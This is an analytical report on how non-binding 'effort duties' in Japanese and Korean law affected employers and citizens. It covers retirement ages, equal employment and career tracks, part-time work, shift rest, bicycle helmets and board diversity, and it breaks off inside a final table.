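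That result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect, so it contradicts Kondo and Shigeoka less than it seems to. With only 713 observations, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of about 41 points to a rise of about 73. A gain of two or three points would be too small to detect in such a sample. The estimate for all men was 5.4 points, also with a wide margin of error. Nishimura acknowledges that the small sample is a weakness.

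Its account of how the rule could fail is more useful. A worker stays on only if the employer raises the retirement age or offers re-employment that the worker accepts. Most firms chose re-employment. They could legally withhold offers from workers who did not meet the criteria, or offer a wage so low that people turned it down. Nishimura calls these "escape routes".

Nishimura also found that, among men who were not working shortly before 60, the younger group was about 27 percentage points less likely to work afterwards, although this result is only weakly significant. Companies that had to keep their own older staff may have hired fewer people from outside, but the data could not show whether the law caused the difference.

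In 2013 the government ended employers' right to choose which older workers to keep, although some employers could continue using their existing criteria for a transitional period. Jiang (2021), in *Do employment promotion policies affect employment or job transfer among older adults?*, compared people born before and after April 1953 to measure the combined effect of that change and a further rise in the pension age. Employment barely changed, but job transfers and resignations increased. The reform had also allowed companies to meet their obligation by placing older staff at affiliates, and Jiang concludes that some of the old ways of leaving a company remained.

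### Korea's late start

Korea's effort duty dates from a 1991 statute on older workers, which required employers that set a retirement age to try to make it 60 or later. In *정년 60세 이상 의무제 시행의 고용효과 연구* ("The employment effects of mandatory retirement at 60 or later"), Jaeryang Nam (남, 2018) of the Korea Labor Institute treats the old rule as only a recommendation.

Korea's best-efforts duty had not made 60 the usual retirement age by 2015. Nam reports that the average that year was about 57 among workplaces that set a retirement age, and that many still used 55. If none retired people before 55, at most 40% of these workplaces could have had a retirement age of 60 or higher. Japanese firms had passed that share by about 1985, before they were under any duty.

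The Korean duty also had no effect at the many small workplaces without a retirement age. Only about a fifth of all Korean workplaces had one in 2017, although the figure was 73.7% among those with 30 or more workers and 94.7% among those with a union.

In May 2013 Korean legislators made it compulsory for employers to set any retirement age at 60 or higher. The rule took effect in January 2016 for most employers with 300 or more workers and in January 2017 for smaller ones. If an employer sets a lower age, the law treats it as 60. Employers that still used 55 therefore had to raise it by five years at once.

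Nam expected many companies to respond by getting rid of workers earlier. The argument starts from a model by the American economist Edward Lazear, in which companies pay workers less than they produce when young and more than they produce when old. Both sides accept this because it rewards loyalty, and the retirement age is set so that total pay matches total output over a career. A law that delays retirement by five years adds five years of pay above output, so the company pays the worker more over a career than the worker produces.

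Suppose a worker of 53 expected to retire at 55 and can now stay until 60. The company would have to pay the worker more than he or she produces for five extra years. It can offer part of that excess as a lump sum if the worker leaves now. The worker may accept, because the lump sum plus wages from another job can be worth more than staying. Korean companies already had a custom of such buyouts, known as honorary or voluntary retirement. A law meant to lengthen careers could therefore lead workers to leave earlier, especially after it passed but before it took effect.

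Nam compared employment in 2011 and 2015 at workplaces that had a retirement age in both years and at workplaces that had one in neither. With the fullest set of controls, those with a retirement age had about 13% fewer workers than the comparison with the other workplaces would predict. Correcting for workplaces' choice of whether to have a retirement age widened the gap to about 17%.

These numbers may be unreliable. Nearly half of the workplaces with a retirement age had 100 or more workers, but none of the comparison workplaces did. A quarter of the comparison workplaces were in construction, against 3% of those with a retirement age. Statistical controls cannot do much to correct for size when one group has no large workplaces. Three simpler versions of the corrected estimate also imply a gap of about 40%, which is hard to believe for a rule that had not yet taken effect.

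The study also treated workplaces that already retired people at 60 the same as those that retired them at 55, although the law required nothing new of the former. It measured total employment, so it cannot show whether older workers took buyouts or employers hired fewer young people. Nam raises the possibility that the law affected young and old workers in opposite ways, but these estimates do not test it. They are consistent with early exits but are not good evidence that these were common.

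### Why the results differed

The pension age explains the choice of target better than it explains uptake by employers. In Japan, retirement at 55 left workers waiting five years for a pension that started at 60, which made 60 an obvious target for the government and the unions. The later steps towards 65 followed the pension schedule almost exactly. But Nam reports that Korean workers also faced a gap between retirement and pension, even after the move to 60. Such a gap creates demand for later retirement but does not lower its cost to employers.

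Subsidies are not a sufficient explanation either. From 1973 to 1986, Japan paid employers to raise the retirement age, but the share of firms with retirement at 60 kept rising at about the same pace after the payments stopped. The subsidies may still have mattered early on, when few firms had raised the age and the first ones took a risk. Korea also spent money, but on wage-peak schemes, which it supported until the end of 2018. Under these schemes, pay falls or stops rising after a certain age so that the company can afford to keep people longer.

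The effect of follow-up is harder to judge. Japanese officials could order employers to draw up plans and could publish employers' names, and Japan eventually set a deadline. Japan's record alone suggests that orders and publicity were not enough, since the 6% hiring quota failed with some of the same tools and retirement ages rose no faster in the years after 1986 than before. The deadline may have made the difference after 1990. It is much less clear how hard Korean officials pressed employers, so the comparison cannot show what stronger pressure would have achieved in Korea.

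Pay is the explanation with the best evidence. Japanese companies had begun to flatten the pay of older staff by 1981, five years before the effort duty, so an extra year of employment cost them less by the time officials started to press them. Nam describes Korean pay as starting low and rising very steeply with service. Only 7.0% of the workplaces in Nam's survey had a wage-peak scheme in 2011, twenty years after Korea enacted its duty, and 14.2% had one in 2015. Workplaces with a scheme also had better employment growth.

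Asao thinks Japanese firms flattened pay partly because they were raising the retirement age, so cheaper older workers were a result of the change as well as a condition for it. Even so, the contrast between the two countries suggests that an effort duty has more effect when employers can limit the cost of complying, and gives them little reason to act when each additional year of employment is expensive.

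Japanese firms also had time to raise the retirement age in stages. In the late 1970s many raised it from 55 to between 56 and 59, and only later to 60. Nam recommends a similar pace for any further increase in Korea, with the retirement age rising by one year every one to three years.

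## Formal compliance and avoidance under Japan's equal employment law

Equal treatment of women is much harder to check than a retirement age, which is a single number in a company's work rules that anyone can check. An employer can delete every mention of sex from its rules and still hire and promote people much as before. Many large Japanese companies did roughly this after the Equal Employment Opportunity Law of 1985, which only required employers to make efforts toward equal treatment in the decisions that matter most to a career.

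### What the 1985 law required

Before 1985, Japanese labour statutes prohibited sex discrimination only in pay. A woman who lost her job because of her sex had to argue that her employer had violated public order, an argument courts had accepted several times. *Equal Employment Opportunity Act, Having Passed the Quarter-Century Milestone* (Yamada, 2013) lists rulings against employers that made women leave when they married or had a child. In 1981 the Supreme Court also ruled against Nissan, which had made women retire five years earlier than men. The government needed a wider law because it wanted to ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women by 1985.

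| Employer's decision | From April 1986 | From April 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and hiring | Effort duty | Ban on discrimination |
| Assignment and promotion | Effort duty | Ban on discrimination |
| Training | Ban, but only for off-the-job courses | Ban for all training |
| Retirement and dismissal | Ban on discrimination | Ban on discrimination |

The 1986 bans added little. The one on retirement and dismissal codified what the courts had already decided, and the ban on training excluded the on-the-job training through which employees learned their work. New rules could have made more difference in recruitment, assignment and promotion, where legislators chose effort duties instead of bans.

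Officials justified that choice on the grounds that Japanese companies planned careers around how long they expected people to stay, and women on average left sooner than men. Yamada objects that this is statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges an individual by the average of a group, and that a law against discrimination cannot be based on it. The objection is strong, since a woman who meant to stay until retirement had weaker protection because other women had left early.

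Kimie Iwata (岩田, 2025), who worked on the bill as a deputy section chief, recalls employers telling officials that they could not treat women who left when they married like men who stayed until retirement. When the bill ended in a compromise, Akamatsu, who headed the bureau, consoled her staff by telling them to give birth to a small law and raise it big.

The labour ministry's 1986 guidelines set out what employers should try to do under the effort duties. Apart from the rules on recruitment, they asked employers not to exclude women from particular jobs, and not to transfer them to worse ones because of marriage or age. They also asked employers to give women access to promotion, without harsher conditions on attendance or length of service and without a disadvantage in promotion exams. These requests all concerned the rules for getting into a job or grade, not how many women got in.

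### What changed in the first year

Employers had been hostile to equal treatment. Nakata and Takehiro cite a 1979 survey by the Japan Productivity Center in which 82% of managers disapproved of it. The main employers' association, Nikkeiren, warned that the equal employment law would "cause chaos in personnel management systems".

Yet many of them changed their rules quickly. Araki reports that job advertisements for one sex disappeared, and that companies opened positions to women with university degrees, began giving men and women the same starting pay, and stopped using separate personnel systems for the two sexes. His source is a 1987 article by Sugeno, so these changes came within about a year of the law. Upham also changed his mind in 1987.

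The boom of the late 1980s does not explain changes this early well. It began only around the end of 1986, after employers had made many of the hiring decisions that Upham and Sugeno could observe. A labour shortage may persuade a company to hire more women, but it does not explain why so many companies stopped advertising for one sex and equalised starting pay at the same time. The effort duty very probably had an effect of its own here, even though it was not backed by fines or a power to publish the names of companies that ignored it.

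But everything on the list is either a written rule or something that happens on the first day of a job. Upham wrote too early to see whom these companies would train and promote. Araki calls the progress "outward" equality and warns that problems might persist in a more complicated form, giving the two-track career system as an example.

### How two tracks kept the old division

In a typical large company before the law, men joined as future managers, while women did simple supporting work and were expected to leave when they married. Companies began to replace these arrangements with career tracks around 1986, according to a labour ministry notice of January 2007.

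1. The company abolished its separate categories for men and women and set up two tracks with neutral names. The managerial track (*sōgōshoku*) covered planning, sales and development work and led to senior posts. The clerical track (*ippanshoku*) covered routine office work.
2. It attached conditions to the managerial track, such as frequent job rotation and a willingness to move anywhere in the country. Clerical staff did not have to move.
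3. New recruits chose a track when they joined. Since women did most of the housework and childcare, the conditions put many of them off.
4. The company trained, paid and promoted people according to their track. A woman who earned less than a man of the same age did so, on paper, because she was a clerical employee.
5. Moving from the clerical to the managerial track later was possible in many companies but rare.

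Some companies deliberately influenced the third step. The ministry's current guidance on career tracks includes among its examples of illegal practice asking only female applicants in interviews whether they would accept a transfer, and opening a track to both sexes on paper but not in practice.

The 1986 guidelines mostly allowed the two-track system, because the managerial track did not formally exclude women. The clerical track could be for women only, because the law protected women but not men, and officials regarded a job reserved for women as a favour to them. Yamada gives the example of a company that offered men full-time jobs and let women choose between full-time and part-time. Officials treated this as more generous to women, although in practice the company would end up with full-time men and part-time women.

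The tracks were based on the same reasoning that officials gave for the effort duty. A survey report by the Japan Institute for Women's Empowerment & Diversity Management (21世紀職業財団) describes the tracks as largely a response to the law. According to an explanation it cites, large companies in particular adopted them because women there left much earlier than men. Management offered a clerical career to those who expected to leave and a managerial one to those who wanted to stay. Companies therefore wrote into their personnel rules the average difference between men and women that legislators had declined to override.

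This account is more favorable to employers than the usual one, and it has some merit. In *Abe's Womenomics Policy*, Nagase describes how large firms had earlier picked male graduates for a fast track closed to women. After 1986 a few women could enter the equivalent track. The law gave those women access to a career, but most other women got the same jobs they would have had anyway, under a new name.

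The tracks spread fast among the largest employers. By 1992, 49.3% of companies with 5,000 or more staff had them, and in 2012 the share was still 46.8%. Sugeno gave them as his example when he told Marinaro how little had really changed. In a 2026 pamphlet, the labour ministry (厚生労働省) called the system an invisible barrier between the sexes.

Companies complied only formally, but they did redesign their personnel systems even though they could not be punished under the law. If they had thought the effort duty was meaningless, they could have kept their old categories.

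### Employment, pay and promotion after 1986

The economist Yukiko Abe has done much of the statistical work on what happened to women afterwards. For *Long-Term Impacts of the Equal Employment Opportunity Act in Japan* (2013), she used individual records from a large government employment survey from 1982 to 2007. Each survey questioned different people, so she grouped women by education and five-year birth period and compared the groups at the same ages. Her main measure was the share of all women in a group, working or not, who had regular jobs.

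Until about age 40, female university graduates who started work after the law were more likely to have a regular job than those who started before it. In their early forties, they were only slightly more likely to have one. Women with less education saw no such gain. Part-time work also rose among women, continuing a trend that began before the law.

The gain for graduates shrinks further after controlling for marital status. Abe (2011), in *The Equal Employment Opportunity Law and labor force behavior of women*, found no increase in regular employment when she looked at married and single women separately. Younger graduates were marrying later or not at all, and single women were much more likely to have regular jobs.

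For example, suppose that 80% of single graduates and 30% of married graduates have regular jobs, both before and after the law. If the share of graduates who are married falls from 70% to 50%, the overall rate of regular employment rises from 45% to 55%, even though neither single nor married women are any more likely to have a regular job.

Better careers may themselves lead women to marry later. If so, comparing women within each marital group removes part of the law's effect, so the comparison does not show that the law had no effect and that later marriage explains the change. Abe cites a study by Edwards and Sakai that suggests such a link. It found that women who chose their education after the law were more likely to go to a four-year university and less likely to marry before 30. The comparison does support Abe's narrower conclusion that the law did not increase the number of women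 who had both a family and a career.

#### The boom and other rival causes

The effects of the law are harder to separate from those of the economy here than for the first-year changes. The law applied to private employers throughout Japan at once, so there is no similar group of companies without it to compare. Surveys came every five years, and only the 1982 survey predates the law, so the earlier trend is hard to establish.

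Abe's data continue long after the boom. In the recession of the late 1990s, young people of both sexes lost access to regular jobs, but female graduates did better than male graduates, which the boom alone cannot explain. However, the later gains cannot be credited to the effort duty alone either, because a right to childcare leave arrived in 1992 and the ban on discrimination in 1999.

Abe also found that regular employment of young female graduates rose most in Tokyo, where, unlike in the country as a whole, it rose among married women too. She suggests that Tokyo had more of the service and managerial jobs that the law could affect, whereas graduates elsewhere more often worked as teachers or public officials. This finding comes closest to comparing jobs more and less exposed to the law, but the comparison is rough because the boom was also strongest in Tokyo and service jobs grew there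 for other reasons.

#### Pay and length of service

Asia News Network's *Where Japanese women stand 40 years after Equal Employment Opportunity Law* reports that women earned 59.6 yen for every 100 yen men earned in 1985, and more than 70 yen in the 2010s. The pattern behind this increase does not fit the 1985 law well, although the law's supporters would naturally cite the increase in its favor.

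Abe (2010), in *Equal Employment Opportunity Law and the gender wage gap in Japan*, followed birth cohorts in wage data from 1975 to 2005. The gender wage gap narrowed less among people with the same level of education than it did overall, so part of the overall narrowing came from women's rising education. In Abe's later survey, the women who caught up with men in pay and length of service were mainly the less educated, especially those over 40. Young graduates, who had gained most in access to regular jobs, made little progress on either measure.

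Other economists have split the pay gap into a part explained by differences such as education and length of service and an unexplained part. Their results conflict. Abe reports that Hori, comparing 1986 with 1994, attributed most of the narrowing to a fall in the unexplained part, where a decline in discrimination would appear. Kawaguchi, comparing 1990 with 2000, attributed it mainly to women staying longer in their jobs. According to Nagase, the characteristics of men and women at large firms became more alike between 1984 and 1994, but the difference in what employers paid them for the same characteristics grew. Large firms were also the ones that had adopted career tracks, so this finding fits the idea that the tracks held women's pay down, but it does not prove it, because firms were also changing their pay systems for other reasons.

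The evidence of an effect is weakest for promotion. Yamada reports that women's share of section chiefs rose from 1.0% in 1980 to 5.1% in 2011, and their share of subsection chiefs, the rank below, rose from 3.1% to 15.3%. Women who entered the managerial track in 1987 would have needed many years to reach these posts, so a slow start is only weak evidence against the law. But the period includes twelve years of the ban, and the share of section chiefs rose only four points in three decades, so a large effect from the effort duty is unlikely.

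The estimates fit the history of the two tracks fairly well. Firms hired more female graduates, particularly in Tokyo, but the women's pay and length of service relative to men were much the same as for earlier graduates.

### The Part-time Work Law

Many Japanese women worked in neither track. They were part-timers, often middle-aged and married, and a separate statute governed their treatment. Under the Part-time Work Law of 1993, employers were to consider the balance between part-time and regular staff, and to endeavor to provide appropriate working conditions and training. The Diet added the reference to balance while debating the bill.

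Fourteen years later, the Diet made part of this binding. The 2007 revision banned discrimination in pay, training and benefits, but a part-timer had to meet three conditions to be covered:

- the same work and the same level of responsibility as a regular employee
- a permanent contract, or a temporary one renewed so often that it amounted to the same thing
- the same prospect of transfers and changes of job as a regular employee

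For everyone else, employers still only had to endeavor to provide balanced pay and training. Marinaro cites a 2011 survey of 10,000 firms by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, in which 0.1% of part-timers qualified for full protection.

The third condition had much the same effect as the transfer requirement on the managerial track. Part-timers usually took the job because they could not move, and regular employees had to move when told. An employer could therefore give both groups the same tasks and still treat them differently. Employers also controlled whether this difference existed, because they decided whom to transfer. The statute did not cover people whom the company called part-timers but who worked full-time hours.

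A further revision, in force since April 2015, dropped the condition about contracts but kept the one about transfers. It also added a rule that differences in treatment must not be unreasonable.

Both statutes required equality among people in comparable positions but let the employer define those positions. Officials have since tried to correct this weakness in the equal employment law. Under the ministry's current guidelines, two groups of employees count as separate only if their work and transfers differ in practice, not just in label. Since the 2006 revision, requiring transfers for a post without good reason can also count as indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex.

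### Whether the waiting period did harm

The effort duties took effect in April 1986, and the ban followed thirteen years later, in April 1999. Marinaro gives the two-track system, which hardly existed before the law, as her main example of employers using such a period to get around the coming rule. Araki, writing twelve years before Marinaro, thought the period was useful because it changed attitudes until the ban became acceptable.

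The dates give Marinaro only partial support. Companies introduced tracks as soon as the law arrived and did not need a decade to invent them. Nor did the ban stop them. Japan's labour ministry (厚生労働省, 2008) examined 123 companies that had career tracks:

| When the company introduced tracks | Companies |
|---|---|
| 1985 or earlier | 7 |
| 1986–1998, under the effort duty | 51 |
| 1999 or later, under the ban | 57 |
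| Unknown | 8 |

About four companies a year set up tracks under the effort duty, and about six a year did so under the ban. This comparison overstates the increase because it leaves out companies that adopted tracks early and then dropped them. Still, about half of the companies with a known adoption date set up their tracks after discrimination had become illegal.

This suggests that the definition of equality was more to blame than the delay in banning discrimination. Even if the Diet had banned discrimination in 1985, large employers could have responded with the same two tracks if the guidelines still covered only the exclusion of women.

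The delay did hurt women on separate career tracks, who, as the Nomura Securities ruling showed, had no claim for the years before April 1999. Without the delay, courts could have begun examining the tracks in the late 1980s, when companies were still setting them up and could have changed them more easily.

The best evidence on how the ban affected companies that had used the waiting period in this way comes from the sociologist Eunmi Mun. *Why the equal employment opportunity law failed in Japan* (Mun 2016) summarises her study of more than 1,000 listed companies from 1985 to 2009, along with interviews with personnel managers at 20 companies. She found that how companies responded to the ban depended on how they had responded to the effort duty.

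Companies that had brought women into their main workforce without creating tracks hired even more of them after the 1997 revision. Some companies with tracks renamed them or invented new ones, arguing that the division reflected different functions. Others abolished the clerical track, gave its work to outside staff and stopped hiring women for it, so they employed fewer women than before. Mun calls this "negative compliance", since a company that hires no women for a job cannot treat them unequally in it.

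Mun's findings support Marinaro's charge better than the dates do. A company that had spent the waiting period getting around the duty was well placed to get around the ban. But companies with tracks probably differed from those without them from the start. They may have been the ones most opposed to equal treatment, and they might have resisted an immediate ban just as hard. Banks and insurers, which made up over a quarter of the ministry's 123 companies, also had strong reasons to cut clerical staff after the boom collapsed. And the government was loosening the rules on temporary workers at the time, which Mun considers important. Without that change, outsourcing would have been much less attractive.

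Araki bases his case largely on the silence in 1997 of employers who had predicted chaos in the 1980s. Attitudes had presumably shifted somewhat since the 82% figure of 1979, and the companies that went on to hire more women seem to fit the gradual acceptance he describes.

Companies with tracks may instead have accepted the ban because they did not expect it to burden them much and because, as Araki concedes, the same revision gave them something they wanted. The silence in the advisory council is consistent with either explanation.

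Employers were not especially well prepared for the ban either. In December 1998, four months before it took effect, the national association of job-advertising magazines wrote to the labour ministry about a survey it had run that July. From the responses, the association gathered that many employers were struggling to work out what they had to do. It wanted a smooth introduction, so it had reason to stress the difficulties. Some of the confusion may also have been about a new rule, since the 1997 revision outlawed most women-only advertisements. Still, thirteen years of practice had not made equal recruitment routine.

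Araki and Marinaro disagree less than it appears. Araki claims only that people could no longer openly oppose equality, at least as an idea. That seems right, and it is compatible with Marinaro's view that companies had arranged to be equal on paper. But Araki's argument does not establish that waiting produces a better rule. Part-timers waited a year longer than the women covered by the equal employment law, but the ban they got protected one in a thousand of them.

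## Measured uptake of recent duties without penalties

The evidence on the effort duties of the 1980s comes mostly from surveys taken years apart. Some newer duties are easier to track because officials count compliance regularly. Since 2019 Japan has asked employers to try to give staff a minimum rest between shifts and offer work up to age 70, and cyclists to try to wear helmets. Korea has told its largest listed companies not to have single-sex boards, with no penalty for those that do. Uptake ranges from about 7% of firms for rest intervals to 81% of companies for mixed boards.

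### Work up to age 70

Since April 2021, Japanese employers that do not already offer work until age 70 have been required to try to do so. They can abolish the retirement age, raise it, or keep people on after they reach it. Miyuki Maruyama (丸山, 2023), in *今後の定年法制に関する一考察* ("A consideration of future retirement law"), points out that they can also offer freelance contracts or work on social projects, neither of which involves employment.

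Every June the labour ministry collects reports from firms with 21 or more regular workers. In its December 2025 results, 34.8% of the 237,739 firms that reported had one of the five measures, up from 31.9% a year earlier and 25.6% in 2021. Nearly all of the growth since 2021 came from schemes that keep people on after retirement age. Only 132 firms used freelance contracts or social projects.

The duty cannot account for all of the 34.8%. The count was made in June 2021, two months after the duty began, and Maruyama cites a survey from that February in which 32.4% of firms had no plans to respond and another 14.9% did not know what they would do. Many of the firms that complied in June had probably offered such work already. Maruyama also cites an estimate that in 2019 about a tenth of firms let anyone who wished work until 70, but that is a stricter standard than having a scheme, so the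 two figures cannot be compared to show a trend.

The same reports contain a rough benchmark for the 9.2-point rise since 2021. Over the same four years, the share of firms with a retirement age of 65 or above, or none, rose almost seven points, from about 28% to 34.9%, although no law required the change. The duty may therefore have added only two or three points to the growth in work up to 70. The benchmark is imperfect because the duty may also have led some firms to raise their retirement age to 65 as a step toward employing people until 70.

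Labour shortages are the obvious alternative cause. According to research that Maruyama quotes, employment of people over 65 had already grown considerably in the 2010s in transport and personal services, and at small firms and firms without unions. Small and medium-sized firms are still ahead, at 35.2% compared with 29.5% for firms with more than 300 workers. However, the larger firms have gained more since 2021 (11.7 percentage points compared with 9.0), which a shortage concentrated in small firms does not explain very well.

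Local labour offices advise firms that have no measure in place under either the best-efforts duty or the binding duty to offer work up to age 65, which 99.9% of firms satisfy on paper. The two duties share a reporting system and most of their permitted measures, so the 65-percentage-point gap in uptake shows that reporting and advice achieve little by themselves. The gap does not measure the effect of making a duty binding, because employers have had much longer to adapt to the age-65 duty and employing people for five more years costs more.

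### Rest between shifts

Japan's legal limits on overtime apply to monthly and yearly totals, so a worker can finish very late one night and start early the next morning. Since April 2019, employers have had to endeavor to secure rest between one day's work and the next. The Sagamihara Chamber of Commerce (2025) describes this rest as a certain period and gives no minimum number of hours.

The labour ministry measures uptake by surveying a sample of firms with 30 or more regular workers. In 厚生労働省's *令和７（2025）年就労条件総合調査の概況* (2025), the share of firms with a rest interval was 6.9% in January 2025, up from 5.7% a year earlier. With 3,820 replies, that 1.2-point rise is not much larger than chance could produce. The duty could have added at most seven points in almost six years, even if no firm had a rest interval before 2019.

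In the same survey, 78.7% of firms had no plans to adopt the system and were not considering it. Of all firms, 15.7% gave never having heard of the system as a reason, slightly more than the year before. An effort duty cannot influence an employer who does not know about it, and this lack of awareness was much more common among small firms than among those with 1,000 or more workers.

The most common reason, given by 57.3% of the firms with no plans, was that staff did little overtime. If these firms are right, their workers already get enough rest, and a written rule would be easy to adopt but change almost nothing. This is the reverse of formal compliance, because the conduct may be fine without the rule. The 6.9% is therefore a poor measure of how many workers get enough rest.

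Large firms are more likely to have adopted a rest interval, and 20.1% of those with 1,000 or more workers have one. But among the large firms with no plans to adopt one, 20% to 23% cited each of three practical obstacles: too much work for too few people, customers who need attention at all hours, and more complicated timekeeping. A rest interval would matter most in workplaces with these obstacles.

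### Bicycle helmets

A revision of Japan's Road Traffic Act has required all cyclists to endeavor to wear a helmet since April 2023. Police count helmeted cyclists once a year at four places in each prefecture, near stations in the morning and near shops in the afternoon. According to Yamaguchi Prefecture's summary of the early counts, about 4% of cyclists in 13 prefectures wore helmets in February 2023, and the national average was 13.5% that July. Hiroshima's prefectural police (2025) report that it had reached 21.2% by 2025.

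The jump from 4% to 13.5% is misleading because the first count left out some of the prefectures with the highest rates, including Ehime. A fairer comparison uses prefectures that appear in both counts. The 2025 figures below come from a ranking in *自転車ヘルメット着用率の地域差の実態と課題* ("Regional differences in helmet wearing") by Aoki, Asai, Ishihara and colleagues (2025), students at Nanzan University.

| Prefecture | February 2023 | 2025 |
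|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| Okayama | 4.3% | 18.7% |
| Kyoto | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Hiroshima | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Hyogo | 1.9% | 9.8% |

Average helmet wearing among cyclists in the five prefectures rose from 4% to 13% in about two and a half years. Little besides the duty and the campaigns around it seems likely to explain so large a rise, so this is fairly good evidence of an effect. But the effect was small, since almost nine in ten cyclists there still rode without a helmet.

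#### Why prefectures differ so much

In 2025 the rate was 70.3% in Ehime and 7.2% in Osaka. Saitama Shimbun (2026), a regional newspaper, reported in December that the latest rates were 70.6% and 9.5%. The national duty is the same in both places, so it cannot explain the gap.

Ehime's own ordinance on safe cycling, which the prefecture uses to promote helmets, took effect in July 2013. By July 2023 the helmet-wearing rate there was already 59.9%. The national duty was then only three months old, so it is unlikely to have produced most of that.

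But an early start is not necessary. Yamaguchi's rate rose from 8.6% in February 2023 to 49.9% in 2025, while neighbouring Hiroshima's rose from 4.2% to 11.5%. The difference must have a local cause, and figures from Fukuoka's prefectural police (2025) suggest that schools may be a large part of it. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of high-school pupils wearing helmets in Fukuoka rose from 8.1% to 44.1%, while the share of adults fell from 9.7% to 9.2%. The overall rate rose from 12.8% to 20.6%, but it would have been only about 13% if the high-school rate had not changed. The police do not give the cause, but such a sudden change in one age group looks like the result of something schools did.

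This also affects how to read the high rate in Ehime. When Ehime Prefecture (2025) surveyed residents aged 18 to 79 online, only 40.6% of the 239 cyclists said they wore a helmet even some of the time. The police count includes schoolchildren and the survey does not, so they may account for much of the difference.

Measured uptake also depends on where people count. Fukuoka's police counted at 36 sites and found 20.6% uptake, while the national count that year was 11.2% for the prefecture. Small differences in the national ranking therefore mean little.

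#### Cost and habit

A bicycle helmet costs far less than five more years of employment, but most people have to buy one before they can wear it. In a survey by the city of 相模原市 (Sagamihara), 7.4% of residents wore a helmet, 6.1% owned one but did not wear it, and 41.4% did not own one. Most of the rest had no bicycle. A little over half of the residents who owned a helmet therefore wore it. That share would be lower if everyone were given a helmet, because people who already want to wear one are more likely to buy one.

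Helmets also have drawbacks besides their price, such as flattened hair. Kobe Shimbun (2026) reported that in July 2026, Hyogo officials and the cosmetics company Kao showed pupils at Takasago High School how to fix it.

Among adults, growth in helmet use seems to have slowed after the first year or two. In Aomori prefecture, it rose from 2.5% in 2023 to 9.1% in 2024, then fell to 7.5% in 2025, according to the prefectural capital (青森市, 2025). In Aichi, where local governments pay up to 2,000 yen towards a helmet, surveys at 42 sites found that 16.5% wore one in June 2025 and 17.7% in June 2026. Japan introduced on-the-spot fines for cycling offences unrelated to helmets in April 2026, and the publicity may have contributed to that small increase.

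Of the 142 cyclists in the Ehime survey who never wore a helmet, 59.2% said they would if a law required it and carried a penalty. The sample is small and people often overstate what they would do, but these cyclists had already lived under a local ordinance for twelve years and a national duty for two.

### Mixed boards in Korea

Korea's Capital Markets Act forbids listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won from having single-sex boards. The provision's wording is mandatory, so it is not an effort duty, but the law firm Shin & Kim (2022) notes that it has no penalty clause. According to Asia Economy's *Urgent Need to Increase Female Directors' Participation on the Board*, the clause was a recommendation when a standing committee of the National Assembly examined it, and legislators made it mandatory later in the review.

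The law came into force in August 2020 and gave companies two years to comply. In April 2022, four months before the deadline, 136 of the 167 companies covered (81%) had a woman on the board, according to a count by a Korean corporate governance research institute cited in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 (2022).

There is no matching figure from before the law, but other data allow a rough estimate. Deloitte (2024) found that women held 8.8% of Korean board seats in 2023, more than double their share in 2021, so the 2021 share was below 4.4%. Large Korean boards have 7.5 members on average, according to Myeong-hyeon Cho (조명현, 2026) of Korea University. At that size, 4.4% of seats would be one woman for every three boards, so at most a third of companies could have had a woman on the board in 2021. Deloitte's sample may include companies the law did not cover, and the board-size figure is more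 recent. Even with a generous allowance for those differences, the share of companies with a woman on the board rose steeply just before the deadline.

Complying was easy, since a company needed only one woman on its board, and most companies seem to have stopped there. With an average board of 7.5 people, one woman per board would give women 13% of seats, and their actual share in 2023 was lower. Korea was still among the bottom five of the 50 countries in Deloitte's study.

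Investors could also apply pressure where the government did not. Shin & Kim expected institutional investors, and the firms that advise them on shareholder votes, to start judging Korean boards by the diversity standards they already used abroad. The Korean Women Lawyers Association also criticized the 31 companies that had no woman on their boards in April 2022, calling compliance a clear legal obligation whether or not the law punished a breach.

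### Which features go with high uptake

| | Work to 70 | Rest intervals | Helmets | Mixed boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Must endeavor | Must endeavor | Must endeavor | Must not have a single-sex board |
| Who is asked | Employers | Employers | All cyclists | 167 large listed companies |
| Yes-or-no outcome | Yes, one of five measures | Partly, as each firm picks the hours | Yes | Yes |
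| Main cost | Five more years of pay | Little, unless staff work late | A helmet and some inconvenience | One board seat |
| Who checks | Labour offices, from each firm's report | Ministry, from a sample survey | Police, by counting riders | Investors and researchers, from company disclosures |
| Earlier uptake | 25.6% (2021) | 5.7% (2024) | About 4% (13 prefectures, February 2023) | Probably under a third (2021) |
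| Latest uptake | 34.8% (2025) | 6.9% (2025) | 21.2% (2025) | 81% (April 2022) |

A clear yes-or-no outcome is not enough to ensure compliance. Helmet use is at least as easy to check as anything else in the table, yet four in five cyclists did not wear one. A company without a woman on its board is just as easy to spot, but it is also publicly identifiable and its shareholders can vote accordingly, whereas police can count cyclists without knowing who they are.

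A light burden does not guarantee uptake either. Firms whose staff rarely work late could introduce a rest interval with almost no burden, but most see no point in it. Korean companies had a reason to give up a board seat because investors and campaigners were asking for what the law required. The burden probably matters more once somebody is pressing for compliance, which is consistent with the history of retirement at 60 in Japan, where employers had already begun to hold down older workers' pay.

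The evidence on official follow-up is mixed. Labour offices know which employers offer no work up to age 70 and can approach them, yet uptake has grown only a little faster than the benchmark. Fukuoka's high-school pupils changed their behaviour far more quickly. If schools were responsible, this may be because a teacher sees the same pupils arrive every morning, while a labour office deals with thousands of firms.

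Our best guess is that uptake is high when outsiders can identify who has failed to comply and put pressure on them, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of the features in the table. The Korean rule has the highest uptake, but it also has the firmest wording, the fewest companies to watch and one of the lowest costs, and any of these could be the reason.

The percentages are not strictly comparable either. They cover firms, cyclists and boards at different times after each duty began, and the Korean figure predates the deadline. Governments also choose which duties to measure, and they may be more likely to measure the ones they intend to promote. If so, uptake of the unmeasured duties has probably been lower.

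## How and when effort duties become binding

Legislators have eventually made many effort duties binding, but seldom quickly. In the seven best-documented employment cases from Japan and Korea, the median time between the statute that created the effort duty and the one that made it binding was 14 years, and the average was 15. Three Japanese duties outside employment took 8, 11 and 16 years.

| Duty | Effort duty enacted | Binding duty enacted | Years | Uptake around conversion | Main trigger |
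|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability hiring quota | 1960 | 1976 | 16 | About two thirds of establishments | Fear of a stall after the oil shock |
| Childcare leave | 1972 | 1991 | 19 | 17–19% of firms | Opposition majority in the upper house |
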